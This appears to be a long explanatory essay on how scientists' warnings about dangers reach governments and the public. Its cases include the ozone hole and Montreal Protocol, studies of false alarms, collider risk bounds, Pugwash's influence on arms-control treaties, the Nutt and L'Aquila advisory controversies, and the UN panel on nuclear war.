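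Clouds were the missing part of the explanation. According to NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the oceans and the atmosphere, a ring of wind traps very cold air over Antarctica in winter, and thin clouds form in the stratosphere. Chlorine that would otherwise stay in harmless compounds reacts on the cloud particles, and when the sun returns in spring, the chlorine destroys ozone very fast. Molina and Rowland had been right about which gases were dangerous, but the models built on their work had badly underestimated how much damage those gases could do in one place.

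Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits these gases, on 16 September 1987. Research aircraft were still flying into the ozone hole that month to collect the measurements that linked it to chlorine, so the negotiators acted before the science of the hole was settled. They already had the earlier theory, and some countries had phased out CFCs in spray cans. The treaty at first required only cuts in CFCs, and governments later tightened it into a ban.

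Every country has since ratified the treaty. By November 2026 its parties had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. If policies stay in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to the 2022 scientific assessment, as reported in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* by WMO, the UN's weather agency. The full report of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of 2026.

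The ozone hole in a single year can make recovery look faster or slower than it is. WMO (2026) reports that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA and NASA scientists attribute the 2026 hole's size to unusually strong polar winds and say the ozone layer is still on track to recover this century.

New threats to the ozone layer are smaller and harder to measure. The Montreal Protocol exempted ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use to make other products, because experts thought that only 0.5% would leak and that production would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 3.6% leaks, enough to delay recovery in the middle latitudes by 7 years (range 6 to 11).

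Rocket launches may also destroy some ozone. *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* estimates a loss of 0.29% if the industry grows rapidly, about as much as the ozone layer regains in a decade. With slower growth the estimate is 0.17%, but the range runs from a loss of 0.48% to a gain of 0.13%, so there may be no loss. Better measurements would help settle such questions, but at their 2026 meeting the parties to the treaty could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in the regions that lack them.

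### Eighty-eight supposed false alarms

We can learn little about warnings in general from one success, and critics of precaution have long argued that governments waste money on imaginary dangers. Hansen and Tickner examined this complaint for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. The agency's earlier volume on early warnings had covered only cases in which governments ignored a real danger. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none they considered suitable.

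The two researchers searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaigning groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that someone had called false alarms, most of them from a handful of authors. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a regulator had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", which they set at 67% or more, that the risk did not exist.

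About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the evidence was still uncertain or disputed. In most of the others, regulators had never acted, or the critics had looked at only one of several risks, or reducing one risk would have increased another. Only four cases met both conditions:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture decided on extra planting of corn because it wrongly expected a crop disease to return.
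- In 1976 the US government tried to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977 the United States required labels on the sweetener saccharin because officials believed it caused cancer in people.
- The US Food and Drug Administration was reluctant to allow irradiation, which kills germs in food.

A false alarm can look reasonable at the time, as the swine flu case shows. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and new strains had tended to cause a few cases at the end of one flu season and an epidemic in the next. The head of the government's disease control centre sent his superiors a memorandum with four options and recommended that the government buy 200 million doses of vaccine for the states to give.

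One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but this was not one of the four options. The director thought distribution would take too long once people were falling ill. This was a serious objection, but he and a few colleagues apparently discussed it only during a break. About 40 million people received the vaccine, and the programme led to some deaths.

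Hansen and Tickner started with other people's complaints about regulation, and four out of 88, or about 4.5%, held up. This is not the share of warnings that turn out to be false, because they did not start with a list of warnings and check how each one came out. Their list could not include false alarms that nobody wrote about, or most of the warnings that everyone accepts were right.

The definition also leaves out alarms on which no regulator acted. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Large studies found no link, but vaccination rates in Britain fell while parents worried. This was a harmful false alarm in the ordinary sense, but it is not one of the four because health authorities kept recommending the vaccine. If all the undecided cases proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to more than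 thirty.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings and that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their evidence supports only the claim that people who complain of needless regulation usually have not proved their own examples. The agency's collection of ignored warnings cannot be used to compare how often each occurs, because its editors chose those cases because the warnings were ignored.

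A low rate of false alarms would not necessarily be good. The 1-billion-euro precaution in the earlier example was worth buying at any probability above 1%. If a government took such precautions against a hundred dangers, each just over that threshold, about 99 would turn out to be false alarms, but every precaution would have been justified. This is the problem of inductive risk again, since the acceptable number of false alarms depends on what they cost.

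### A collider and 120 deaths

In 1999, shortly before the Brookhaven National Laboratory near New York switched on a new particle collider, some newspapers asked whether it might destroy the Earth. The machine would smash gold nuclei together. The most discussed fear was that a collision would produce a "killer strangelet", a lump of hypothetical matter that would absorb the nuclei around it and grow until it had consumed the planet. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think this impossible.

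Two groups of physicists also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions in space and on the Moon's surface for billions of years, yet the Moon still exists and stars explode no more often than astronomers expect. The physicists used these observations to work out how high the risk could be.

The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied these upper bounds by the world's population, then about 6 billion:

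| Evidence and assumptions | Upper bound on the risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of the Moon, least cautious | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Rate of exploding stars, main estimate | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Survival of the Moon, most cautious | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Kent noted that these are bounds, not estimates. The real risk may well be zero. But both groups had originally presented the bounds as enough by themselves to show that the collider was safe, which would be true only if people were willing to run it with a risk that high. Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill exactly 120 people. A government that wouldn't should also reject a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone, which is at least as bad.

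Some of the reassurances were mistaken. One group wrote that its result made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But its upper bound on the risk was 2 in 100 million for each ten-year run. Over 50 million such runs, that allows for one expected disaster, so the bound was compatible with the Earth probably being destroyed at some point. The other group at first called a risk of about 1 in 10,000 "a comfortable margin of error".

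Kent compares the bounds with British rules on nuclear waste, which did not accept a risk of more than one in a million a year of killing about five people. Applying the same standard to a risk of killing everyone on Earth gives a limit of about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. Counting everyone who might live in the next billion years makes it 1 in 10²², a figure he admits is controversial. He is not persuaded by the objection that a smaller artificial risk hardly matters because asteroids already threaten us with extinction at a rate of perhaps 1 in a billion a year. He argues that a company could not excuse killing people by pointing out that everyone dies eventually.

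Alvaro de Rújula, who led the group that used exploding stars to bound the risk, replied that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. The Brookhaven group withdrew its reassuring remarks after Kent criticised them. It then said it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable and that the theoretical arguments were convincing enough without the bounds. As far as Kent knew, the laboratory never sought new approval on this revised basis, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original version.

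In 2008 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, published a safety review of its Large Hadron Collider that answered the worry mainly with more physics. According to the review's calculations, cosmic rays had already given the Earth the equivalent of about 100,000 complete runs of the collider's programme. By Kent's method, this evidence alone would fall far short, because it is compatible with a risk of around 1 in 100,000, or more than 60,000 expected deaths. But the review also covered the Sun and other stars, where vastly more such collisions have occurred. It included very dense stars because a dangerous particle created by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, while one created in a collider could stay behind. The review found no danger, but it did not propose a level of risk that would have been too high.

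Kent seems right that the original bounds could not show the collider was safe. But nobody can be sure to within one part in 10¹⁵ that a scientific argument is free of error, so his stricter limits, taken literally, might rule out many experiments that nearly every physicist considers harmless. Kent replies that more theoretical work and cautious early tests could have reduced the Brookhaven bounds a good deal. He also wants society to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in it. That would be useful even if the limits ended up less strict than his.

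### The reputation trap

A scientist who suspects a danger may keep quiet because the idea sounds disreputable. The philosopher Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, thinks this is particularly worrying for catastrophic risks, which tend to be new and rare, with so little data that anyone who studies them has to speculate. He helped found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012 partly to lend respectability to subjects that he and Martin Rees agreed had a "flakey" reputation.

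Price's main example is cold fusion, which is nuclear fusion at around room temperature. The chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons claimed to have achieved it in 1989, but other laboratories failed to repeat their results, and most physicists came to regard the field as pseudoscience. Price says it then fell into a "reputation trap", in which scientists ignore new results because the subject is disreputable, and anyone who takes the results seriously becomes disreputable too, so the field isn't assessed fairly however much evidence there is. He argues that this is irrational, because a failure to repeat an experiment is only ever a provisional reason for rejecting it.

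Later events have weakened the example. In 2015 Price was hopeful about Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who claimed to have a working reactor. Rossi's American backer later said that it had tried for three years to confirm his results without success, and the two sides settled a lawsuit in 2017. A Google-funded team re-examined cold fusion and reported in *Nature* in 2019 that it had found no sign of the effect, so the trap evidently did not deter everyone from studying it. Cold fusion is also a proposed source of cheap energy, so the example shows how scientists treat an unpopular claim but does not show them suppressing a warning.

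Oreskes has more direct evidence from interviews that she and two colleagues conducted with scientists who work on environmental assessments. Many said that speaking up in public would damage their credibility, apparently with other scientists. Several climate scientists mentioned James Hansen, who testified to Congress about global warming in 1988, as a cautionary tale. They worried much more about overstating a threat than about understating one. We cannot tell from interviews how many warnings scientists have withheld as a result, but the interviews suggest that scientists face real pressure not to speak up, as Rowland did from his colleagues.

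Price's remedy is for scientists to consider a wider range of ideas, since wrongly dismissing a catastrophe could lead to millions of deaths. But he concedes that far more fringe proposals have come to nothing than have been vindicated by later scientists. Reviewing them all would be expensive. Take the earlier example of a 100-billion-euro danger that a government can prevent for 1 billion, after a review that costs 10 million. Reviewing a thousand such warnings would cost 10 billion euros. If one in a thousand is real, the reviews save about 99 billion. If only one in 100,000 is real, they save about 1 billion on average, and the government would do better to ignore all the warnings.

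A quick first look would be much cheaper. If an expert could spend a week on each warning for 5,000 euros and reliably pick out the real ones, checking all thousand would cost 5 million euros, which is worth paying even at the lower rate. But the expert would make some mistakes, and these would probably follow a pattern, because someone who shares the profession's view of what is disreputable will tend to dismiss the same warnings that everyone else does. It would help to have several people from different fields take the first look, and to ask whoever raises the alarm what finding would change their mind.

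## How does scientific advice reach governments, and why is it often ignored?

A scientist who finds a danger still has to tell someone with the power to act on it. Scientists can reach a government in several ways, which differ in what an adviser can say and whether anyone has to listen.

| Channel | Example | What it allows | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing adviser | A chief scientific adviser | Quick, private advice while a decision is still open | The adviser depends on ministers' goodwill and cannot easily criticise them in public |
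| Statutory committee | Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs | Formal advice that ministers have a legal duty to seek | The committee has to stay within its subject |
| Academy of sciences | The US National Academy of Sciences | Access to the best experts in most fields | Many academies regard politics as outside their mandate |
| Unofficial meeting | The Pugwash Conferences | Frank talk with scientists from hostile countries | Participants cannot commit their governments, and the public hears little |
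| Unsolicited statement | The Göttingen declaration of 1957 | Freedom to say anything | Nobody has to read it |

Official channels work worst for problems that are not yet obvious. Gottstein and Matz say that government-appointed committees usually handle clear-cut questions well but often have no authority to answer questions they haven't been asked. In fields such as nuclear weapons and space technology, almost every expert works for a government, so Gottstein and Matz think academies should form committees of independent scientists who know enough to check the official experts' work.

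A public statement can attract a lot of attention without changing policy much. The Göttingen declaration caused a lasting stir in West Germany and enraged the chancellor, Konrad Adenauer. But according to Sachse (2016), in *Die Max-Planck-Gesellschaft und die Pugwash Conferences*, his plans for nuclear weapons eventually failed mainly because West Germany's allies had reservations about them.

### Five reasons for ignoring advice

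Gottstein and Matz think most politicians prefer their own plans and listen to scientists only when the advice supports those plans. They give five more specific reasons but no cases, so the examples here come from other sources.

Governments that follow scientific advice may have to take unpopular measures and could lose the next election as a result. Economists have long recommended putting a price on carbon dioxide emissions as a cheap way to reduce them. Australia introduced one in July 2012. The governing party lost the election in September 2013 to opponents who had promised to abolish the price and did so the following year. Voters had other complaints about that government, including years of infighting, but politicians elsewhere could see that a carbon price might lose them votes.

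A government may also reject advice because the opposition has taken it up. In 1956 Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, called for an end to hydrogen bomb tests, and some scientists supported him. President Eisenhower dismissed the idea during the campaign, but in August 1958 he offered to suspend American tests while the nuclear powers negotiated a ban. He could hardly have adopted the proposal before the election without giving Stevenson a victory. The delay probably had other causes too, since some of his own advisers opposed a ban and experts from East and West had agreed on how to detect tests only shortly before his offer.

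Politicians sometimes do not understand the advice, or they receive it without an explanation. When Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 to discuss international control of the bomb, he spoke softly and in long, heavily qualified sentences. He said afterwards that they had not spoken the same language. Churchill might have rejected a clearer speaker too, because he was determined to keep the bomb secret. Gottstein and Matz add that politicians are right to be suspicious of unexplained advice, because it may be based on doubtful assumptions or designed to achieve a single goal without regard for side effects.

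Advice can also leave out things that politicians have to consider. In September 2020 SAGE, the British government's scientific group for emergencies, put a short lockdown at the top of a list of measures to consider at once against the coronavirus. The group had not assessed the economic effects, and noted that ministers would have to weigh them too. Ministers chose milder restrictions, partly to protect the economy, and then imposed a lockdown on England from 5 November. A body that covered medicine, economics and schooling could have given ministers a fuller comparison, but it would have needed more time, and they might have made the same choice.

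Finally, scientists may send their advice too late or to the wrong person. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan unless it had refused published terms of surrender. They sent it through the army, whose officers held it until the beginning of August, and Truman apparently never saw it before Hiroshima. A month earlier, Franck's group had finished its report ten days after the government's committee had decided. Gottstein and Matz say scientists find it hard to learn who really prepares a decision, and at what level.

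Politicians are to blame when they put elections or party rivalry first, but scientists could do a good deal about advice that is unclear, narrow or late. The list omits lobbying by companies, such as the chemical industry's attacks on Sherwood Rowland, and disagreement among experts, which lets ministers choose the expert who suits them. A politician may also understand the advice but have different priorities. The federal and Bavarian governments differed in this way over the reactor near Munich, and it would be unfair to say that either had ignored its scientists.

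In 1993, and again in 2010, Gottstein suggested that academies set up committees to find out why so many proposals for solving global problems had had no effect.

### An American committee looks for European partners

The US National Academy of Sciences created its Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) in 1980 to inform the Academy's members, build up a group of independent weapons experts, and talk to scientists abroad. From June 1981 CISAC met regularly with a similar group from the Soviet Academy of Sciences to discuss subjects including missile defence, weapons in space and biological weapons. The two groups issued no joint statements, but CISAC kept American officials fully informed. In 1985 the Deputy Secretary of State asked it to hold seminars for him and other senior officials, so it evidently had access to people who made decisions.

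According to Gottstein's history of the Amaldi Conferences, CISAC was looking for a European counterpart when it wrote to about a dozen European scientists in February 1986. Eleven of them, including Gottstein, came to Washington that June. The Americans asked them to find out whether their institutions would form a similar committee.

The institutions were reluctant. Heinz Staab, president of the Max Planck Society, said the society had no mandate to advise the government, and the Royal Society in London and the French Academy of Sciences gave similarly evasive answers. The Royal Society later asked three of its fellows to study the proposal, and they considered a "low key" group limited to strictly scientific questions. Only the Accademia dei Lincei in Rome set up a committee modelled on CISAC, on the initiative of its vice-president, Edoardo Amaldi.

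Gottstein thinks the academies were afraid of "meddling in politics". Some also had practical reasons. The physicist Rudolf Peierls explained that the Royal Society's members were all natural scientists, and that political and social science belonged to the British Academy. There was also some condescension toward the Italians. Ronald Mason, who led the Royal Society's group, remarked on Italy's lack of experience with nuclear weapons, and Staab disliked the Italians' openness before they had produced any serious results.

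Sachse gives a longer history for the Max Planck Society. Most of the scientists who signed the Göttingen declaration had close ties to it, and they had been willing to oppose their own government in public. They found it harder to join Pugwash, which would have meant working against nuclear war alongside colleagues from the Eastern bloc. From the mid-1970s the society moved further away from Pugwash, while the West German government increasingly gave it a prominent role in cultural diplomacy. Public money paid for most of the society's work, so its leaders risked a lot by annoying the government. The mandate was a real obstacle, but it probably also gave them a convenient excuse.

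Because the academies were reluctant, Amaldi asked their presidents only to name scientists who might like to come to Rome as individuals. The presidents did not object. In June 1988, 46 scientists attended, 19 of them Italian. They followed Pugwash's rules, which barred the press and forbade participants to reveal who had said what. About 60 came the following year, including scientists from the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Amaldi died that December, and his colleagues continued the meetings, which were later named after him. They had held 18 by 2010.

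Gottstein thought this arrangement had one advantage over Pugwash, which wanted both to advise governments and to encourage public protest against them when necessary. Ministers are unlikely to confide in scientists who may later lead protests against them. The Amaldi participants avoided this conflict by seeking no publicity, but they also gave up a way to pressure governments that did not listen.

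It is hard to tell what the Amaldi Conferences achieved. They kept a network of independent experts going through years of great political change. Gottstein and Matz report that foreign ministry officials and parliamentarians attended in a few cases, and that interested German departments could obtain the proceedings, but they do not name a decision that a conference changed. Europe still had no equivalent of CISAC in 2010. Gottstein regretted not taking the steps needed to apply the same model to other global problems. Several colleagues had supported the idea, but it would have been a full-time job with a lot of travel.

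### Did Pugwash help to bring about the treaties?

Pugwash's supporters make much larger claims for it. Gottstein and Matz, quoting the Pugwash office, say the meetings played "useful background roles" in preparing five treaties: the partial nuclear test ban (1963), the Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention (both 1972), and the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993).

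Street reported a slightly stronger claim in 2025, writing that people widely credit Pugwash with "laying the foundations" for the main treaties of the Cold War. The Soviet physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov had claimed at least as much in 1972, in a draft report that appears in slides from ICTP, the physics centre in Trieste. He listed six agreements that he thought had resulted from Pugwash proposals, including a ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed. But he had been president of Pugwash and was reporting to the leaders of his academy, so he had good reason to describe the work as a success.

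Historians are more careful about claiming that Pugwash influenced governments. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, point out that many relevant documents are still secret and that informal conversations leave few traces. They think Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may also have influenced governments directly. They mention that statesmen such as Henry Kissinger and Mikhail Gorbachev acknowledged its work, though this is weak evidence of influence because politicians risk nothing by praising a peace organisation.

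The best evidence concerns the ABM Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. Limiting these defences can make people safer, because if one country builds a shield, its enemy is likely to build more missiles to get through it. The country with the shield may also be tempted to attack first, because the shield would then need to stop only the few missiles that survived the attack.

American scientists put this argument to their Soviet colleagues at a Pugwash conference in India early in 1964. The Soviet government was slow to accept it. In June 1967 Premier Alexei Kosygin told President Johnson that defending one's country was moral and that the two countries should limit offensive weapons instead. Five years later they agreed to have at most two defended sites each, with at most 100 interceptors per site. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whose *Unarmed Forces* Kraft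 and colleagues call the seminal work on Pugwash, traces how the argument reached Soviet policymakers through scientists who had attended such meetings.

There were other routes to the same conclusion. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the argument directly to Kosygin in 1967. Missile defence was also expensive and did not work very well. In 1969 the US Senate narrowly allowed an American system to go ahead, which gave the Soviet Union something to bargain over. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, part of an online discussion of Evangelista's evidence, argues that if the talks had any effect, they were needed to make Soviet negotiators propose extensive limits and feel enthusiastic about them, but not to produce the treaty itself, which might have come from ordinary bargaining.

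The test ban negotiations show that scientists' advice can reach heads of government and still not achieve its purpose. In September 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting in London suggested using sealed automatic instruments, or "black boxes", to detect underground explosions. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy offering to accept some automatic stations. The proposal helped the negotiations, but the two governments could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow as well, and the 1963 treaty left out underground tests. The baby-tooth survey, the wider protest against fallout and the Cuban missile crisis also contributed to the treaty.

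In *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, a talk at a Pugwash meeting in Hiroshima, the physicist von Hippel (2025) argued that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists if the public is engaged. His examples included the 1963 and 1972 treaties. If he is right, private meetings worked partly because of public pressure, and it would be a mistake to assess their effect separately.

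Evangelista also credits Pugwash with a role in the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Gottstein and Matz's list omits this treaty but includes the Chemical Weapons Convention, for which the published histories offer much less evidence of Pugwash's influence. The political scientist Kubbig (1998) calls the Pugwash scientists "icebreakers" and values their meetings as a place to communicate, but he finds clear limits to their influence in the archives. Christiansen and Simonen (2025) describe a "modest impact on world politics". This seems a fair judgement of an organisation with very little money, and even a small contribution to a treaty between nuclear powers could have been worth far more than the meetings cost.

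Critics have also objected that Soviet participants were not really independent, and some portrayed Western scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. The Soviet participants' lack of independence made it harder for the two sides to reach the truth together, but it helped in passing on messages, because a Soviet scientist who reported to his government was more likely to get an American argument heard in Moscow.

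Gottstein represented Pugwash in West Germany from 1975 to 1987, according to *Zur Geschichte der Pugwash-Bewegung in Deutschland* (Neuneck and Schaaf, 2007), so he was in a good position to judge the later meetings. He and Matz observe that as relations between East and West improved, many other unofficial channels opened and Pugwash became less visible. They think it still fulfils its purpose of bringing experts together for serious discussion. They say it is hard to determine whether governments act on the experts' conclusions.

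### What officials do with evidence

Researchers can't test experimentally how Pugwash affected the Cold War, but they can test whether officials act on evidence about smaller matters. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in Brazil, where mayors have considerable power over local policy.

In the larger experiment, researchers randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors attending a convention in 2016, shortly before their terms started, and invited them to a 45-minute session on raising tax revenue. A presenter explained that reminder letters make more people pay their taxes, described the trials that had found this, and handed out a summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders.

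About 38% of the invited mayors attended the session. In the control group, about 32% of municipalities used reminder letters, and attending raised this by about 10 percentage points. Because the mayors who attended may have been keener than the rest, Hjort and colleagues compared all the invited mayors with all the others, then adjusted for the share who had attended. Inviting 100 mayors led about four more municipalities to use the letters. The estimated effect of attending has a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere between almost nothing and about 20 points.

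Few of Gottstein and Matz's reasons for ignoring advice applied to these mayors. The letters were cheap, brought in money and weren't tied to any political party. The presenter explained them clearly at an event run by an association the mayors trusted, just before they took office. Governments would presumably be much less likely to follow advice to spend heavily on a danger voters have never heard of. Hjort and colleagues also admit that a plain recommendation, with no evidence at all, might have worked equally well.

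The other experiment tested how 764 officials, mostly mayors, learn from research. They first guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. They could then see the result of a real study if they gave up some of their tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. After seeing a result, they moved their estimates an average of roughly a third of the way towards it, although about a quarter did not change theirs.

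The officials paid more attention to larger studies, but probably not enough. In one comparison, the larger study had a sample about eleven times the size of the smaller one's. Under a standard model of learning, it should have had about eleven times as much weight relative to the officials' earlier beliefs, but it had less than twice as much. There was little sign that the officials dismissed results they did not like. This may vary with the setting, since Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville found in 2020 that policymakers gave more weight to good news about a programme than to bad news.

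Even governments that run their own trials often fail to use the results. Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed up 73 trials in 30 American cities, most of which tested small changes to letters and other messages to residents. The cities adopted the changes in only 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence made little difference. They were much more likely to adopt a change to a letter they already sent than to start sending a new one. This kind of inertia, which is missing from Gottstein and Matz's list, can block advice that nobody opposes.

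In the US Congress, Max Crowley and colleagues randomly assigned some legislators' offices to a programme that put them in touch with researchers on child and family policy. Those offices then introduced more legislation that drew on research than the control group did. The trial measured how legislators used research, which is easier to observe than the quality of their laws.

### Rules to keep advice independent

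Advice can also go wrong because advisers tell ministers what they want to hear. Gottstein and Matz propose several safeguards. For the most important subjects, a law or decree should establish the advisory commission, guarantee its independence, and set how members are chosen and how long they serve. The government should disclose whom it asked, what they recommended and how it responded. The commission should include every relevant discipline but exclude legislators and people with close ties to industry. Leading research institutions might draw up the list from which the government chooses members.

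Gottstein and Matz are particularly critical of the expert bodies under international agreements such as the conventions on climate change and biodiversity. Governments appoint the members as their representatives, and no rule governs how members are chosen. Members are also not necessarily expected to depart from their government's position.

The British drugs council that David Nutt chaired met many of these conditions. It was established by law, published its advice, and had to have members with experience of medicine, pharmacy, chemistry, the pharmaceutical industry and other fields. Gottstein and Matz might have objected to including the industry. Ministers had to consult the council before changing a drug's legal class but could reject its advice. In 2008 the council recommended leaving cannabis in the lowest class, C, but the government moved it up to B. In February 2009 the council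 recommended moving ecstasy down from A to B, and the government refused.

Nutt made his disagreement public. In a journal article he compared the risks of ecstasy with those of horse riding, and in a lecture published in October 2009 he argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy. He also criticised how ministers had treated the evidence. On 30 October Alan Johnson, the Home Secretary, asked him to resign, writing that Nutt could not be "both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy".

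Johnson had a point about campaigning, because a minister needs to be able to trust an adviser. But comparing the harm that drugs do was Nutt's field, and the council's job was to recommend how the law should treat them. A chair who could not repeat in a lecture what the council had already published would not have been very independent. The safeguards did not protect his position, but they let anyone read the council's advice and see that ministers had rejected it. Five other members resigned within two weeks.

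In March 2010 the government published principles for its dealings with scientific advisers. Under these principles, advisers have academic freedom and ministers should explain publicly why they have rejected advice. Neither side should undermine mutual trust, a rule that a minister could still use against an outspoken adviser. A year later Parliament removed a legal safeguard by abolishing the requirement for the drugs council to include particular professions.

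The L'Aquila case in Italy raised the opposite worry, that experts had been too willing to help officials reassure the public. Small earthquakes had been shaking the town for months when six experts and Bernardo De Bernardinis, a senior official of the Civil Protection Department, met there on 31 March 2009. One seismologist said a large earthquake was unlikely in the near future but nobody could rule it out. De Bernardinis told a television interviewer that the situation was favourable because the small shocks were releasing energy, which is not a sound reason to dismiss the risk of a large earthquake. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people.

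Prosecutors charged all seven with manslaughter and causing injury through negligence, accusing them of assessing the risk superficially and giving people incomplete and contradictory information. Many newspapers wrongly reported that the scientists were on trial for failing to predict the earthquake. Some residents usually slept outdoors after a strong tremor, and relatives testified that the reassurance had persuaded victims to stay inside that night.

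In October 2012 the court convicted all seven over 29 of the deaths and sentenced each to six years in prison. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts. It upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for manslaughter over some of the deaths but cut his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions in November 2015.

The final verdict fits the distinction between advising and deciding quite well, because the courts held the official, not the experts, responsible for what he had told the public. But the experts' independence was in doubt before the meeting began. In a telephone call that investigators recorded, De Bernardinis's superior, Guido Bertolaso, called the meeting a "media operation" to calm people down. Rules on appointments would not have prevented this. It would have helped more if the experts had published their own short statement that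 evening, saying that a large earthquake was unlikely but possible and that many of the town's old buildings would not withstand one.

The first verdict could also have made advice worse. An expert who risks prison for reassuring people but not for alarming them has a strong reason to issue false alarms or refuse to advise.

### The UN panel on nuclear war

The United Nations is trying out a more independent kind of international advice. On 24 December 2024 the General Assembly decided to set up a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, and it has since created another on artificial intelligence. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, the members are to study the local, regional and global effects of a nuclear war over periods from days to decades. They will cover the climate, radiation, public health, farming, ecosystems and the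 world economy. The United Nations says its last study of this breadth dates from 1988.

The Secretary-General appointed the 21 members in July 2025, which avoids the problem of experts representing their governments. They come from fields such as nuclear science, medicine and agriculture. The chair is the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto, a former deputy director-general of the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to TWAS, an academy in Trieste. The Nation Thailand's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* reports that the panel meets every three months and has seven working groups, which will review existing papers as part of their research.

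In April 2026 the panel consulted governments, experts and other organisations in New York, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026). The panel's report is due in 2027, when the General Assembly will consider it. The panel's mandate is to draw conclusions about the effects of nuclear war and identify gaps in the research. The mandate does not include comparing policies, so governments or other advisers will have to work out the options.

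The nuclear-armed states have the most power to act on the UN panel's report, but China was the only one that voted to create the panel. Ireland and New Zealand proposed it, and 144 countries supported it, according to the British campaign group UNA-UK. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* records that only France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against. The United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea abstained.

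The deputy chair, Masao Tomonaga, is a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki. He told reporters that he hoped to influence the nuclear states by showing scientifically that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". His experience is a good reason to have him on the panel, and he has been open about his aims. But part of the panel's job is to investigate whether a nuclear war would kill everyone, and a government that dislikes the report could quote him to argue that the panel had decided beforehand. The panel can best answer this by publishing its assumptions and uncertainties, along with any evidence that large numbers of people would survive.

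## What happens when scientists warn the public through the media?

Scientists who cannot get ministers to listen can try to reach voters instead. Martin Rees recommended this in a 2013 speech, which The Conversation published as *Astronomer Royal on science, environment and the future*. He said politicians notice headlines and full postbags, so scientists may have more influence by publicising their research and letting the media do the campaigning than by using official channels. But a newspaper article or television interview has room for very little of what a scientist knows and has to leave out most of the doubts.

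### Effective or honest

In 1989 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider told *Discover* magazine that researchers face a "double ethical bind". As scientists, they have promised to tell the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts", but as human beings they also want to prevent a disaster, and for that they need public support and a lot of media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios", he said, and make simple, dramatic statements that hardly mention the doubts. He said that no formula could solve this and that each scientist had to find a balance between being effective and being honest, which he hoped meant being both.

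Critics often left out that last sentence. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon quoted Schneider in the American Physical Society's newsletter as saying that scientists "should consider stretching the truth", which Schneider had never said. Simon told the editor about the error after the issue had gone to press. Schneider replied that he had been complaining about soundbites, not recommending exaggeration. This is the natural reading of the whole passage, though "we have to" was an unfortunate choice of words.

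Schneider's two remedies were for scientists to look for metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to back up their short statements with articles and books for anyone who wants the details. His favourite metaphor was loaded dice. Greenhouse gases make some rolls more likely, but nobody can tell from one roll, or one hot summer, that the dice are loaded. He also wanted scientists to tell audiences that "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions, while "what to do" is a choice about values.

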